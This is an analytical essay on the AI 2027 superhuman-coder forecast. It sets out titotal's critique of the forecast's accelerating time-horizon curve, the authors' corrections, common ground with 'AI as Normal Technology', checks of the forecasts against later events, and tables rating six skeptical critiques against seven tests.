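A fluent argument can persuade judges and opponents, but anyone with a forecasting model's code can check it for mistakes. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders test influential AI forecasts as severely as scientists test climate models. AI 2027, published in April 2025, has had such a test. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

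The authors supported their dates with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extended the trend in METR's 80% time horizon until it reached a chosen length. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.

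The main technical criticism comes from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The critic, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, objected to a growth curve to which Lifland gave 45% of the probability. The curve starts with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After n doublings, the time that has passed is

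t = T₀(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T₀(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r),

where T₀ is the first doubling time and r is 0.9. However large n becomes, this sum never exceeds T₀/(1 − r), or 45 months. Writing α for 1 − r and H₀ for the starting horizon, the horizon at time t is

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

With the authors' numbers, the horizon after t months is 15 minutes divided by (1 − t/45)^6.6. It reaches 38 hours after two years, about five working years after three years, and infinity after three years and nine months.

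For a given first doubling time, the date when the time horizon reaches infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. If the horizon began at 15 nanoseconds, it would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes and one more month to reach infinity. A Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Because the forecast changes so little with the model's main measurement, much of it comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

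titotal also showed how little the data could do to justify that shape. METR's graph had only 11 points. A fitted version of the authors' curve and a different accelerating curve matched them almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves with a plausible story behind each put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

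The program and its presentation also had errors. When run backwards, the model implied that AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, though Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3% to 30%. The authors also publicized a graph that the model had not produced, and they fitted a curve to a research benchmark but did not use the result in the simulation.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of these points and defends the idea of accelerating growth. A time horizon compares an AI with people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length never drops below the threshold success rate, and its horizon is infinite. The horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some stage to become infinite with a finite amount of computing. The response adds that long tasks have more skills in common than short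 ones do, so extending the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years may be easier than extending it from one minute to two.

This is a good answer to the complaint that an infinite horizon makes no sense. But it only shows that growth must accelerate eventually if AI is to surpass people at everything. It gives no reason to expect the acceleration to begin at 15 minutes, or each doubling to take 10% less time than the last.

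The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the one bug titotal had found delayed Lifland's median date by nine months. Together, all the corrections, including a few of the authors' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler model, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. When the critique first appeared, Lifland had written that it wasn't strong enough to move the overall median significantly, but he later added that it might be.

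AI Futures Project considers such corrections normal in a young field. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, recalls, for example, that Sanders's forecast put the computing needed to run transformative AI eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. He thought this was far too much. But his objection mainly affects one of the ten conditions, that running costs fall far enough, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% probability. Even if that condition were certain, the product of all ten probabilities would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%. Kokotajlo would have to dispute several other conditions or show that one breakthrough could satisfy many of them.

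Finding faults in a model removes a reason to believe its forecast but doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. titotal offered no alternative model and advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that this advice is hard to follow without some idea of how likely AGI is by 2030, and that the critique gave no figure. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi praised titotal for sharing code and letting the forecast's authors check the critique first, but thought that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

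### What the two camps agree on

AI 2027 appeared in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology", and the two came to represent opposite views. Members of both teams met for two days to look for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. They described their shared expectations in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025.

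Their statement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Both teams thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They agreed that until then AI would spread gradually, and that in 2029 systems might still fail at booking a flight. The three AI 2027 authors who signed had moved their median forecasts from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

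Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with the AI Futures Project about how developers could build strong AGI. They think it will need years of feedback from real-world use, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research first and then overcome the remaining obstacles quickly. The project calls this disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and expects the loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they find it hard to identify a middle ground.

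Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same about risk, where short-term questions explained little of the disagreement. People in both debates can agree about the next few years yet disagree completely about what comes after, so several years of accurate predictions may not show who is right. In the joint statement, however, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

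### Grading against events

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Its authors later compared the scenario with events and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, then revised that to about 75%. At a constant 65%, the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028, and at 75%, in about November 2027. So far, the scenario has been too fast by months rather than decades. However, progress on measured tasks may not continue at a constant rate, and the dates of the scenario's boldest predictions haven't arrived yet.

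The disputed growth curve has hardly been tested. After 12 months it predicts an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours, while steady doubling every 4.5 months predicts 1.6 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon in early 2026 was about four hours, above both predictions, but METR's measurements are far too noisy to tell the curves apart at that stage. After 24 months, in spring 2027, the disputed curve predicts 38 hours and steady doubling predicts 10 hours.

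The outcome at the end of 2027 will be weaker evidence for choosing between these forecasts than people may expect. If no superhuman coder has appeared by then, a skeptic who gave that outcome a 98% chance will have done better than the corrected model, which gave it 70%. But the result will favour her forecast by only 98 to 70, or 1.4 to 1. Against the original model, which gave the same outcome 45%, the ratio would be 2.2 to 1.

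Erdil's forecast has been too slow by the same standard of pace. In his model, the growth rate of chip sales falls by about 30% after each doubling, so sales should be growing by 0.7 doublings a year, or 62%, by late 2026. The four big buyers' capital spending was growing by 0.88 doublings a year, or 84%, which is about 125% of his pace. Capital spending isn't the same as chip sales, so this is only weak evidence against his forecast.

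According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Nobody can grade this prediction confidently, because he set no threshold for "fairly general" or for how often the assistant could fail.

The joint statement's predictions have had mixed results. Both teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's games in September 2026 fits that prediction, though a claim that something is "possible" is hard to prove wrong. Both teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts have already cast doubt on that, unless "independently"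 excludes work on problems chosen by people or "science" excludes mathematics.

Other skeptical forecasts aren't due yet. Ord expects a slowdown from 2027, and Patel has given even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any office job as easily as a person does. A forecast that something won't happen by a given date can't be confirmed until that date, though it can be proven wrong sooner. Skeptics who want credit before then need to publish intermediate predictions, as AI 2027 did.

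### The seven tests applied to six critiques

The verdicts in the two tables below are editorial judgments and don't come from any source. A total would be misleading because the tests differ in importance. For example, a skeptic can quickly replace outdated evidence, but an argument that would also rule out general intelligence in human brains needs a new premise. Erdil does well largely because his forecast is precise enough to test, but his main assumption, that growth will slow, remains unproven.

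The first table covers critiques that deal mainly with what machines can do and what building them requires.

| Test | Landgrebe and Smith | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition, date, probability | Partly: "never" is clear but leaves no room for doubt | Pass: transformative AGI, 2043, 0.4% | Partly: a date for learning on the job, not for AGI |
| 2. Best opposing case | Pass: they answer objections from mathematics and physics | Partly: automated research could help with many conditions at once | Partly: automated research might supply the missing ability |
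| 3. Why the obstacle lasts | Pass: the conditions of human life keep changing | Pass: chip factories, power and robots take years to build | Partly: no good method exists, but a long delay isn't shown |
| 4. Does not prove too much | Fail: people also cope without a full model of the world | Partly: a long enough list makes almost any achievement look unlikely | Pass: it fits human learning and current AI |
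| 5. Results that would weaken it | Partly: they predict failure on new material but not how new | Pass: events can change each of the ten estimates | Pass: an AI that steadily improves at a job |
| 6. Ways around, no double counting | Partly: faster chips won't help, but machines that keep learning might | Partly: the estimates are conditional, but every condition is required | Pass: one obstacle, with written notes considered as a substitute |
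| 7. Current evidence | Partly: newer benchmarks, but an outdated claim about dialogue | Fail: the cost estimates date from 2023 | Pass: still broadly true in December 2026 |

The second table covers critiques that rely mainly on economic evidence.

| Test | Narayanan and Kapoor | Chow and colleagues | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition, date, probability | Partly: "decades", without a probability | Partly: a period of 30 to 50 years, but only "unlikely" | Pass: all remote work, a median of 20 years, 30% within ten |
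| 2. Best opposing case | Partly: they answered self-improvement only in a later guide | Partly: they cover abundance and extinction, not the technical case | Pass: he explains why automated researchers would lack compute |
| 3. Why the obstacle lasts | Pass: safety rules, laws and organizations change slowly | Not applicable: prices don't identify an obstacle | Partly: he assumes the rate of slowdown |
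| 4. Does not prove too much | Pass: it allows fast invention with slow adoption | Pass: it allows that markets may be wrong | Pass: it allows rapid progress for years |
| 5. Results that would weaken it | Pass: strong AGI in use within a decade | Partly: higher interest rates, which have many other causes | Pass: revenue that keeps doubling every year |
| 6. Ways around, no double counting | Partly: new firms could avoid the delays of old ones | Partly: uncertainty about growth could also keep rates low | Partly: better algorithms may need less compute than he thinks |
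| 7. Current evidence | Partly: usage figures from 2024 and 2025 predate the surge in revenue | Fail: later studies found that yields fell on good AI news | Partly: spending has grown faster than his model implies |
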